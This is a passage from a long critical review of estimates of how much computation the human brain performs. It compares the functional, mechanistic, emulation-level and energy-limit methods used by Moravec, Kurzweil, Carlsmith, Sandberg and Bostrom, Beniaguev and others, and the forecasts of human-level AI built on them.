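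Carlsmith reports that some estimates based on such networks are higher than the mechanistic range he finds plausible, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He gives them very little weight because a network's size depends partly on what made it easy to train, and its designers usually care more about accurate predictions than about using little computation. He also gives less weight to retina-based estimates, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. The engineer Ralph Merkle, in *Brain limits*, had independently assumed about 100 operations for a typical retinal computation, but that is also a judgement about programs and doesn't show that the retina is typical of the brain.

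### Moravec's cross-checks

Moravec supported his retina-based estimate with the 1997 chess match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue used special chips to examine 200 million positions per second. Ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so he rated the machine at about 3 million MIPS for chess, or 1/30 of his figure for a brain. The match was nearly equal, which fit his figure if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and Moravec thought that plausible.

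But Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain estimate had been 10^16, the same match would have implied an efficiency of about 1/3,000, which would be hard to rule out. The check also depends on chess at that level requiring a fixed amount of computing. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, while examining about 8 million positions per second on a PC. By Moravec's conversion, that is about 130,000 MIPS, or 1/800 of a brain. Programmers had reduced the computing needed to play championship chess without any change in human brains.

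For his other check, Moravec (1998) compared memory with speed. *Brains, Eyes and Computers* observed that computers had long had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 10^14 bytes, which matches his estimate of 10^14 instructions per second. Sandberg thought one byte per synapse was about right. However, Moravec attributed the ratio to what customers want from machines that work at a human pace, and he named exceptions such as security cameras and audio processors. The ratio has also not lasted in supercomputers. LineShine has about one byte of memory for every 170 FLOPs per second of its HPL speed.

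### Kurzweil's estimates from 1999 to 2012

Kurzweil has changed his method several times. The table sets out his main calculations, in his own unit of calculations per second.

| Year | What he started from | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | All the brain's connections | 10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 200 per second | 2 × 10^16 |
| 2005 | Moravec's retina | 10^9 × 75,000 | about 10^14 |
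| 2005 | A program that locates sounds | 10^11 × 1,000 | 10^14 |
| 2005 | A simulation of part of the cerebellum | 10^4 per neuron × 10^11 neurons | 10^15 |
| 2005 | A detailed simulation of neurons | 10^16 synaptic events × 10^3 | 10^19 |
| 2012 | Pattern recognizers in the cortex | 3 × 10^8 × 100 per second × 3,000 | about 10^14 |

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made a mechanistic estimate like Hall's, but with a tenth as many connections per neuron and twice the rate. He repeated it in Edge's *The Singularity*, saying that in about twenty years a thousand dollars would buy the brain's "20 million billion calculations per second".

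In 2005 Kurzweil put more trust in functional estimates. He reused Moravec's figure for the retina but scaled it up by weight instead of volume, taking the retina's image-processing layer to weigh 0.02 grams and the brain to weigh 75,000 times as much. The neuroscientist Lloyd Watts, whose group had written programs that perform the functions of parts of the hearing system, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 calculations per second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil multiplied by 1,000 to cover the whole brain. For the cerebellum he used a simulation at the University of Texas that needed 10^8 calculations per second for 10^4 neurons, or 10^4 per neuron.

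Kurzweil argued that these results support the method because they agree within a factor of ten, but he scaled the retina by weight and the other two by neurons. If all three are scaled by neurons, the retina gives 10^12 and the results spread over a factor of a thousand. The sound estimate is also an upper figure, because "at least 0.1%" allows a larger share of the neurons and therefore a smaller multiplier. At 1%, the result would be 10^13. Even a thousandfold spread is narrow compared with the range across all authors, which AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives as 10^12 to 10^28.

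Kurzweil's estimates came to 10^14 and 10^15, but he used 10^16 in his forecasts to be cautious. The extra factor of 10 to 100 is a safety margin that he did not calculate.

Kurzweil's figure of 10^19 calculations per second is for copying a particular person, with their memories and personality, which he thought might require simulating individual neurons and their parts. He started again from 10^14 connections. He assumed that each needs five milliseconds to reset, which allows 200 events per second, and rounded the total to 10^16 events per second. He then multiplied by about 1,000 calculations per event to get 10^19, which he treated as an upper bound. His estimate of 10^16 calculations per second is for a machine that does something different, so the two figures are not rival estimates of one quantity.

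In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil described the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles perception and reasoning, as an array of about 300 million pattern recognizers of roughly 100 neurons each. He estimated that one cycle of a recognizer would take about 3,000 calculations and that the brain runs about 100 cycles per second. This gives 9 × 10^13 calculations per second, which he rounded to 10^14. The estimate depends on his theory that the cortex is made up of these recognizers. It also assumes 30 billion neurons in the cortex, whereas the review cited earlier gives 16 billion, but correcting this would only halve the result.

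In his comment on Moravec, Sandberg made a calculation similar to Kurzweil's. He also divided 30 billion cortical cells into groups of about 100 and assumed that the groups act 100 times per second, but he counted the links between them. With about 10^8 groups, each connected to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links, and one instruction for each signal gives 10^16 instructions per second. This is 100 times Kurzweil's figure because Sandberg's computer has to handle every signal between groups, whereas Kurzweil's only has to run a fixed number of instructions for each group.

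### What happens at realistic firing rates?

Kurzweil's 200 events per second is far above Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, and above the ceiling of roughly 2 that Lennie's energy calculation suggests. Substituting 0.1 to 2 in the 1999 estimate gives

10^14 connections × 0.1 to 2 per second = 10^13 to 2 × 10^14

This is 100 to 2,000 times lower than Kurzweil's result. Using 10^15 connections, the top of Carlsmith's range, would raise it to at most 2 × 10^15. The same change lowers the detailed simulation from 10^19 to between 10^16 and 2 × 10^17, which brings the estimate for copying a particular person close to the one Kurzweil adopted for general human ability.

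The higher rate does suit many simulation programs, however, because they advance in fixed steps and update every connection at each step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With steps of five milliseconds, such a program does 200 updates per second per connection. A program that does work only when a spike arrives can do far fewer, because the average spike rate is low. Kurzweil's 200 is a limit on how often a connection can act, like a processor's peak speed. In practice a connection acts 0.1 to 2 times per second, so comparing a computer's sustained speed with the brain at 200 events per second puts the computer at a disadvantage.

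Moravec's estimate doesn't use a firing rate for the brain, so this correction doesn't change it. The lower results from counting connections now overlap with his estimate, but this only weakly supports it. Those results depend on treating the arrival of a spike as a single operation, and his estimate depends on the size of the retina.

### Brains on the price charts

Moravec and Kurzweil each published their brain estimate on a chart of computing power for a fixed sum of money, so that readers could see when the curve would reach the human level. The chart in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) shows 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, rated in MIPS per $1,000. It starts with mechanical calculators, which by 1940 were a thousand times faster than calculation by hand, and continues through a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980.

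No single test has been run on all these machines. A hand-cranked calculator can't run SPEC's programs, so its rating has to come from how long it takes to add or multiply. For recent machines, Moravec converted scores from several benchmark suites. He counted one point on the 1992 edition of SPEC as 1 MIPS, one point on the 1995 edition as 40 MIPS, and one point on MacBench, a test for Macintosh computers, as 0.66 MIPS. He said the suites usually agreed to within a factor of two. Sandberg considered MIPS unreliable for comparing very different systems, but accepted that the error would matter little in an order-of-magnitude estimate. That is probably true for the chart of computing history, which covers many powers of ten.

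Kurzweil's charts give calculations per second per $1,000. Their source lists, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* and *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, include Moravec's data along with computer magazines, museum websites and histories, so his chart does not independently confirm Moravec's. The five paradigms are electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In a 2013 interview for the Computer History Museum, Kurzweil listed MIPS per dollar beside other measures of technological power, such as bits of memory per dollar and the amount of DNA sequenced in a year. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, which discusses the 2005 book, finds his many charts of this kind eye-opening but suspects him of choosing examples that fit, noting that plenty of technologies have not followed such a curve.

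Putting a brain on the same axis is harder to justify. *The Progress of Computing*, by Nordhaus, also put calculators and computers in one series, to compare progress in different periods, but those machines all do arithmetic, so they share a task. Moravec (1998) rated brains by another rule, which he explained in *MIPS and megabytes*, beside a chart of speed and memory. He assigned each animal or machine the power of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. He put a person doing arithmetic at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second, but at 10^14 instructions per second if the computer has to imitate everything a person does. The human level on the chart therefore does not come from a human score on the machines' test.

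Moravec rated animals by the same conversion, with some odd results. He gave a rat's one-gram brain 50,000 MIPS, but called a robot with 100,000 MIPS "mouselike", although a mouse has a smaller brain than a rat. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) puts insects at 1 MIPS, but his paper of the same year rates a housefly at 100 MIPS, allowing 1/1,000 of a MIPS for each of its 100,000 neurons. His figures for the retina allow only a hundredth as much per neuron, which would give the fly 1 MIPS. He meant these ratings as rough milestones for robot builders, and an error of a factor of ten or a hundred may be tolerable for that purpose. They do not confirm the human figure, because they come from the same assumption.

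Moravec and Kurzweil also compared their brain estimates with machine speeds of a different kind. Moravec compared his estimate of 10^13 instructions per second with the speed of a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech, which had scored over 10 trillion operations per second. The cluster's score came from the HPL benchmark, which measures FLOP/s rather than instructions. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that IBM's planned Blue Gene/L, at 360 trillion calculations per second, exceeded his lower estimates for the brain, but that figure was a projected peak speed.

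Moravec knew from experience that a program could run far below a computer's rated speed. In 1992 he tried to run a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. After half a dozen attempts, he had reached only about 40 effective MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop workstation, because the processors spent so long exchanging data. Kurzweil's chart showed $1,000 buying 10^16 calculations per second in 2025. He brought the date forward to about 2020 by counting special-purpose chips and the idle time of computers on the internet. Programs like Moravec's would gain little from either, because special-purpose chips are fast only at the work they were designed for, and computers on the internet exchange data much more slowly than processors in one cabinet.

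Kurzweil believed that errors in the brain estimate would hardly affect his forecasts. He reckoned that an estimate a thousand times too low would mean a delay of about eight years, and one a billion times too low about 21 years. At Hall's rate of 2.5 points per decade, the same errors would cause delays of 12 and 36 years. Kurzweil's delays are shorter because they assume that growth keeps speeding up, as it does on his and Moravec's charts. Moravec found that the time for computers to double in power had fallen from two years to one by the late 1990s. However, the National Research Council's figures for SPEC show slower growth after 2004.

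### Objections to the estimate and objections about software

Critics of Moravec and Kurzweil often attack the brain estimate and the forecast of intelligent machines together. Tim Dettmers (2015), a deep learning researcher, criticized the two inputs to Kurzweil's date separately. He argued that Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's complexity was outdated by neuroscience, and that his estimate of growth was outdated by developments in high-performance computing. If each neuron does much more processing than Kurzweil assumed, his brain estimate is too low. Kurzweil replies that rapid growth soon makes up for a low estimate, but in doing so he defends only the approximate date of his forecast.

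Critics most often accept the number but object that speed is not enough. Duch reminded Moravec that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, yet "not much came out" of it. He regarded speed as one necessary condition, but said that estimates of speed and memory address only a small part of the problem and that programmers would still have to find ways to represent knowledge, time and space. Moravec replied that researchers had underestimated scale. He said that a human brain is only about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, while AI programs had run on machines a hundred million times too weak.

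Hanson questioned the evidence for this. Moravec had shown that chess, speech recognition and image analysis improved as computers became faster. But many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they expected speed to be the limit, and had chosen problems that seemed to need more knowledge. Success in the first group is weak evidence about the second. Moravec answered with a simple model in which $100,000 buys a computer of 100 MIPS and the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with one such machine each reach 10^8 MIPS in year 20. Ten researchers with machines costing $10 million a year reach it in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He thus accepted that progress depends on more than speed, but maintained that a lack of speed was holding AI back at the time.

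Kurzweil also treated software as a separate problem. In the Edge interview, he said many observers accepted his view of the hardware, but the software was more controversial. In 2005 he expected the software about ten years after the hardware, and planned to get it by studying how the brain works. According to the publisher's notes to Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), his prediction of human-level intelligence by 2029 goes back to his books of 1999 and 2005.

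Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the brain's design is manageable. The genome's 3 billion pairs of letters hold about 800 million bytes. Because they contain much repetition, he thought they could be compressed to about 50 million bytes, perhaps half of which concern the brain. Moravec had similarly reasoned that the genome's few billion bits cannot specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one, so the brain must consist largely of regular structures.

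The biologist P. Z. Myers attacked the argument on his blog in 2010, after a talk by Kurzweil, under the title "Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain". Myers wrote that the genome specifies proteins and is not a program for a brain. A brain grows from the interactions of proteins and cells with one another and with their surroundings, which biologists were far from being able to calculate. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome, and meant only that the genome limits how much information the brain's design can contain before a person starts learning.

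That limit is real, but it applies to a genome inside a living cell, which supplies the machinery that reads the genome and the rest of the necessary chemistry. A programmer has no such cell and would have to write code for what it contributes or find another design. Neither side's argument helps to estimate operations per second, because the length of a program does not determine how much computing it needs.

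Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011 that faster hardware would not be enough, because writing the software would first require understanding how the brain produces thought. They expected a "complexity brake", meaning that each further step would take more work because the more scientists learn about the brain, the more detail they find. Kurzweil replied that they had underestimated how much of the brain's structure repeats, and that software had improved as fast as hardware. His example was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 of the speedup, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

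The example shows that software improves, which creates a difficulty for the functional method. If programmers can cut the number of operations a task needs by a factor of 43,000 in 15 years, that number depends on when someone measures it. Moravec's 100 instructions per detection and Watts's 10^11 calculations per second for locating sounds describe the programs of their day. With better programs, both men would have arrived at lower estimates for the same brain.

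## Why do estimates of the brain's computation differ by so many orders of magnitude?

Counting the brain's parts avoids that dependence on the programs of the day, but it requires deciding which parts to count. A computer could represent a patch of cortex by the average activity of its neurons, by the spikes of each neuron, or by the chemistry inside each cell. With a finer description, the computer must update more quantities, and usually more often. Most of the spread between published figures comes from this choice.

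### From groups of neurons to single molecules

Anders Sandberg, who had objected to Moravec's scaling by volume, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the choices in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. This means copying a brain in software closely enough that the copy works for the same reasons as the original. They estimated the computing speed needed at a series of levels of detail, five of which Carlsmith cites:

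| What the computer represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| The average activity of groups of neurons (a "population model") | 10^15 |
| The spikes of every neuron (a "spiking neural network") | 10^18 |
| The chemical contents of the cells as well (the "metabolome") | 10^25 |
| The states of the cells' protein complexes | 10^27 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The last estimate for the brain is 10^28 times the first. At its HPL speed of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, LineShine would in theory be fast enough to simulate the brain's spiking neurons, but about 4.5 million times too slow to simulate its metabolome.

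These figures are very rough. Carlsmith points out that the one for spiking neurons does not fit the method behind the others, since 10^15 elements, 10 FLOPs for each and 1,000 updates per second multiply to 10^19. An informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation suggested that most participants expected the right level to lie between spiking neurons and the metabolome. The participants were not a representative sample of neuroscientists, and even their range spans a factor of ten million in estimated computation.

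Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project to simulate brain tissue, has himself given widely different figures. In 2012 he estimated that a very detailed simulation of the human brain would need 10^18 FLOP/s, and in 2018 he estimated that simulating its molecules in real time would need about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. The second figure is 400 billion times the first because it is for a different kind of simulation, so the gap doesn't imply that he changed his mind about the brain.

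Authors who agree on the level of detail disagree far less. The commonest method, which Hall used and Kurzweil used in 1999, counts spikes arriving at synapses. The versions that Carlsmith collected run from about 10^12 to 10^17. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas supplied the lowest in 1996, and Bostrom the highest in 1998:

Freitas: 10^10 neurons × 10^3 synapses × 10 per second ÷ 64 ≈ 1.6 × 10^12

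Bostrom: 10^11 neurons × (5 × 10^3) synapses × 100 per second × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom assumed ten times as many neurons as Freitas, five times as many synapses on each, and ten times the firing rate, which together account for a factor of 500. The remaining factor of 320 comes from how each converted spikes into operations. Freitas assumed each spike carried one bit and counted 64 bits as one operation, because the largest supercomputers worked with 64-bit numbers. Bostrom assumed each spike carried five bits and counted every bit as an operation. Better measurements of the brain could settle only the factor of 500.

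### Carlsmith's budget

Carlsmith chose his level of detail by considering how cells affect one another. Processes inside a neuron affect behaviour only by changing the signals it sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out everything else. He estimated the FLOPs needed to process spikes arriving at synapses, to determine whether each neuron fires, and to model learning.

The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. Carlsmith's low figure allows one FLOP, a single addition, for each spike. Real synapses are more complicated, because a spike releases the synapse's chemicals only some of the time, and the channels those chemicals open in the receiving cell take time to close. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs per spike to model this gradual effect. Carlsmith's high figure allows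 100, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The firing of neurons can add substantially to the estimate, even though the brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. In this budget, a synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives, whereas most programs check every neuron at every time step, often a thousand times per second or more. The amount of computation then depends on how the program models a neuron. The table gives Carlsmith's examples, scaled up to 10^11 neurons.

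| Model of the neuron | FLOPs per millisecond, one neuron | FLOP/s, whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| A unit from an artificial neural network, updated every 10 ms | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, one compartment | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| A deep network trained to imitate one cell | 20 million | 2 × 10^21 |
| A detailed model of the cell and its branches | roughly 10 billion | roughly 10^24 |

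The unit in the first row adds up its inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive. Eugene Izhikevich's model uses two equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns of real neurons, such as bursts and gradual slowing under steady input. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, from the 1950s, calculates the currents through the main types of channel in the membrane, but treats the whole cell as one compartment with a single voltage. Carlsmith takes the Izhikevich model as a reasonable default. He thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require, so he uses it for his high estimate. The resulting range is again 10^13 to 10^17.

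Nobody knows what rule the brain follows when it learns, so estimates of the computation that learning requires rely on the rules that modellers use. A Hebbian rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, about doubles the computation needed to run them. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a more elaborate synapse, with several variables that change at different speeds so that new memories do not wipe out old ones. It may take 2 to 30 times as much computation as a synapse with one variable. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike for learning, which adds at most 10^17 FLOP/s to the total. Learning could also add a negligible amount, because many of the changes are slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small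 outgrowths that carry many of the synapses, appeared or disappeared over two weeks.

He adds nothing to his estimate for the brain's other signals, which can matter a great deal to behaviour but take little computing to model. Some neurons release neuropeptides, which drift between cells and affect whole groups of them, but a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release a single packet. Glial cells, which are about as numerous as neurons and also exchange signals, mostly respond over seconds.

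Carlsmith's budgets for synapses, firing and learning have almost the same range. Adding them would only triple the estimate, so he leaves it at 10^13 to 10^17. He started from one FLOP per spike and noticed that a factor of 10 to 100 would cover most of the complications he had read about, so the similar ranges don't show that three separate methods agree.

His range also depends heavily on counting synaptic operations per spike rather than per unit of time. At one FLOP per synapse per millisecond, the total would be between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, so the lowest estimate would equal the highest in his range.

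### How confident is Carlsmith?

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. Both probabilities are his own judgments, made after talking to more than 30 experts. He cautions that he is a philosopher by training and that neuroscientists have no consensus. He also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him tend to favor low estimates.

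Counting parts can give a badly wrong estimate even for a machine. NVIDIA's V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle would give 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its actual capacity of about 10^14 FLOP/s. If the brain's synapses are more like the chip's transistors than its arithmetic units, 10^15 FLOP/s is also far too high for the brain. There is some evidence for this. The activity of a local network of thousands of neurons seems to vary along only about ten dimensions, which suggests that many neurons perform redundant computation.

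A count at the wrong level may also make the opposite mistake of leaving out something essential, in which case a model based on it would not work at any speed. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. By 2025, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, models could reproduce specific behaviours.

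As a check on his range, Carlsmith made a functional estimate from vision. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, needs 10^9 FLOPs per image. People can recognize about ten images per second, so the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate. To scale this up to the whole brain, he had to guess how much of the visual cortex does similar work and how much larger the network would have to be to match people fully. If 1% of the visual cortex (0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons) does similar work and the network would have to be a hundred times larger, the estimate is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. With other guesses, his estimates ranged from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

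He admits he made up these inputs, and compares the problem to working out what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The check is still weak evidence against very high figures, because an estimate well above 10^17 would require assuming that the network does only about a thousandth of the work of 1% of the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process images.

### How much does one neuron compute?

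Much of the case for figures above 10^17 rests on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its inputs. Inputs can interact on their way through the dendrites, so their combined effect can differ from their sum. Simple models leave this out by treating dendrites as wires that carry each input to the cell body, where the inputs add up. Channels in the membrane can also produce spikes within the branches. Jason Moore and colleagues reported in 2017 that dendrites in living rats spiked five times as often as cell bodies during deep sleep, and ten times as often while the animals explored. Spikes use a lot of energy, so the dendritic spikes probably do something useful.

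David Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the resulting complexity by training an artificial network to imitate a detailed computer model of one pyramidal cell, a large neuron found in the cortex. They fed random spikes into the model's 1,278 synapses and trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the cell would fire and the voltage at its body. To get a good fit, they needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which accounted for 94.6% of the variance in the voltage. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, this network would give the first a higher spike probability 99% of the time.

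Carlsmith calculated what it costs to run this network. The first layer multiplies 35 time steps of all the inputs by 128 sets of weights, and each of the other six layers does the same with the 128 outputs of the layer before it:

First layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiplications

Other layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million multiplications

He rounded the total up to 10 million multiplications per millisecond. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so one neuron needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and 10^11 neurons need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his range.

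Beniaguev and colleagues traced most of the difficulty to the target cell's NMDA receptors. When they removed these receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. NMDA receptors open channels whose effect lasts relatively long and depends on the voltage already present, so one input can change the effect of another.

The experiment is evidence that a neuron can be hard to imitate, but the brain may not need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledged that the size of their network is only an upper bound, because a longer search might find a smaller one. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same target with a model neuron that had only about 8,000 adjustable parameters. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, a whole brain of such neurons would need 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the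 earlier estimate.

The deep network also does many multiplications by zero. If each synapse receives one spike per second, only about 45 of the first layer's 44,730 input values, which cover 35 milliseconds, contain a spike. A program that skipped the zeros would avoid nearly all of that layer's 5.7 million multiplications.

Beniaguev and colleagues may also have demanded more accuracy than the brain needs. They tried to predict every spike to the millisecond, but real neurons often respond differently to the same stimulus. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the exact timing of spikes matters or only their rate. Carlsmith guesses that the rate is enough in many parts of the brain but not all, since neurons in an owl's auditory system can detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds. Predicting only the rate is much easier. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used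 a two-layer network to predict the firing rate of a detailed model of a pyramidal cell, and it explained 94% of the variance. A single layer, which ignores the dendrites, explained 82%.

Finally, the amount of computation needed to predict a system does not measure what the system can compute. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean a hurricane could run a supercomputer's programs. Locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions, and its complex electrical behaviour appears to amount to taking logarithms, adding and multiplying. A detailed simulation of the cell would need many operations to reproduce what a program could do in a few. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing directly whether a real pyramidal cell can learn a task that a network like theirs can learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. If it could, the case for high estimates would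 be much stronger.

Tim Dettmers had reached a similar total in 2015, 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, by including computation in dendrites and other parts of the neuron. The philosopher Paul Thagard also reached 10^21 by counting proteins, as did the physicist Jack Tuszynski by counting the states of microtubules. This agreement does not make 10^21 more credible, because the estimates are based on different things. If proteins and dendrites both compute at that rate, for example, each estimate leaves out part of the total.

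Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the shape of dendrites limits how much they can add. Suppose that a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A model without dendrites does 1,000 additions and then one non-linear step, such as comparing the sum with a threshold. If that step costs 10 FLOPs, the total is 1,010. Now divide the inputs among ten branches, each with a non-linear step of its own:

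Branches: 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 FLOPs

Cell body: 10 + 10 = 20 FLOPs

The total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, they cannot have more such steps than inputs. Even one step per input would add only about eleven times the original amount of computation.

This argument works for programs that process every input at every time step, but less well for Carlsmith's estimates, which count operations only when spikes arrive. If each of 1,000 inputs receives one spike per second, they require about one addition per millisecond. Updating a hundred branches every millisecond, at 10 FLOPs each, would take 1,000 FLOPs in the same time. Dendrites could therefore raise his estimates a hundredfold or more, unless a program can also update the branches only when spikes arrive. The neuroscientist Eric Jonas told him that dendrites might conceivably add one to five orders of magnitude.

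People who favour simple models can cite some successes. In one set of laboratory recordings, a model that adds up its inputs and fires at a moving threshold predicted 82% of the spikes of an interneuron, a type of cell that mostly inhibits its neighbours, and 60% of those of a pyramidal cell. However, the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites. Simple models also reproduce the rhythms of a circuit of about 30 neurons that drives a crab's stomach, and quite different settings of the cells and synapses produce nearly the same rhythm. But Eve Marder, who has long studied this circuit, says most models cannot reproduce its smooth transitions from one mode to another.

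Artificial neural networks are a broader argument for simplicity. They perform complex tasks with units that do little more than add, which shows that simple units can be enough for intelligent behaviour, though not that the brain's own units are simple. An estimate of the speed needed to do the same tasks by any method depends only on whether simple units are enough, while an estimate for emulating the brain also depends on how complex the brain's units are.

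Some of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Some researchers start with a simple model that has had some success and add detail only when there is evidence that it is needed. Others, including the modeller Erik De Schutter, start with the biology and keep each detail until it is shown to be unnecessary. De Schutter argues that evolution works by adding complexity. Existing experiments cannot settle the dispute because they do not show how a neuron responds to the inputs it normally receives. Nobody can record or control all of those inputs in a living brain.

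### The energy limit

The brain's energy supply offers a way to limit the estimates without knowing how neurons work. The brain uses about 20 watts. Landauer's principle, a consequence of the second law of thermodynamics, gives the least energy that a system must release as heat when it erases one bit of information. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost disorder has to reappear in the surroundings. The minimum is k_B × T × ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, this comes to

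1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit

20 ÷ (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second

Sandberg published a higher limit of 1.6 × 10^22 in 2016. He also started from 20 watts, but put the minimum energy at 1.3 × 10^−21 joules, less than half the correct value. He may have used the base-10 logarithm of 2 in the formula instead of the natural logarithm, which would give his value.

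Converting erasures into FLOPs requires knowing how many bits a FLOP erases. An ordinary computer combines two 8-bit numbers into one and keeps neither of the originals, so it erases at least 8 bits. At 8 bits per FLOP, 20 watts would allow at most about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Practical circuits erase many more bits during the calculation. An efficient design for multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases about 512, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 multiplications per second.

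But the brain may not work in steps that resemble FLOPs, and in principle a computation need not erase any information. For example, a multiplication that also keeps one of its inputs can be undone, so it loses no information. In theory, almost any long calculation can be done reversibly with only a modest increase in time and memory. A brain that worked this way could compute more than its number of erasures suggests, and a computer might need more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s to match it. Landauer's principle alone therefore doesn't limit the FLOP/s required.

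Carlsmith still thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, mainly because the brain is so far from the ideal of reversible computing, which needs hardware that wastes almost no energy. A single spike in the cortex releases 10 to 100 billion times k_B × T, and the brain's signals depend on diffusion, which cannot be undone. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, the fuel of cells, to do the equivalent of one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second, so the limit would be 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This figure depends on Christiano's judgement about biology rather than on a law of physics.

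One of the highest figures in Sandberg and Bostrom's table, 10^43 FLOP/s for single molecules, is about 10^21 times the number of bits that the energy limit would allow the brain to erase in a second. That figure is how much computation a digital computer would need to simulate the brain's physics, and the same method would give an enormous figure for a glass of water.

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, also use the energy limit as evidence for their estimate that the brain has a computing power of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s and a memory of 7.48 × 10^18 bytes. They propose that neurons work in "neural spheres", groups arranged to use as little energy as possible. They simulated spheres of fewer than 1,000 neurons. In one series, they started a five-neuron sphere in 221,551 different ways, and 94% of the resulting activity settled into repeating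 patterns. In their theory, groups with long repeating patterns store memories, and groups with irregular activity process information.

Ma and Guo calculate that the brain would then work at 79% of the efficiency that Landauer's principle allows, and they take this as support for their theory. The support is weak, because any lower estimate of the brain's computation would also stay within the limit. The figure is also hard to reconcile with a 1998 calculation by Simon Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and neurons use between 100,000 and 100 million times the thermodynamic minimum for each bit they handle, an efficiency of 0.001% at best. Ma and Guo can reach 79% only by assuming that the same activity carries far more information. Experiments on living tissue are needed to test whether a noisy brain could tell so many patterns apart, because simulations of ideal neurons cannot show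 this.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* also proposes experiments to find out how much detail matters. They would begin with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, recording neural activity, wiring and molecules in the same individual animals in as much detail as possible. Researchers could then test which features an emulation needs to behave like the animal. Stephen Larson, who works on a simulation of *C. elegans*, similarly told Carlsmith that one successful model of a simple nervous system would set an upper limit on the complexity required, and that researchers could then simplify the model step by step. Such a result would provide a measurement for one species, but human neurons might need a different amount of detail.

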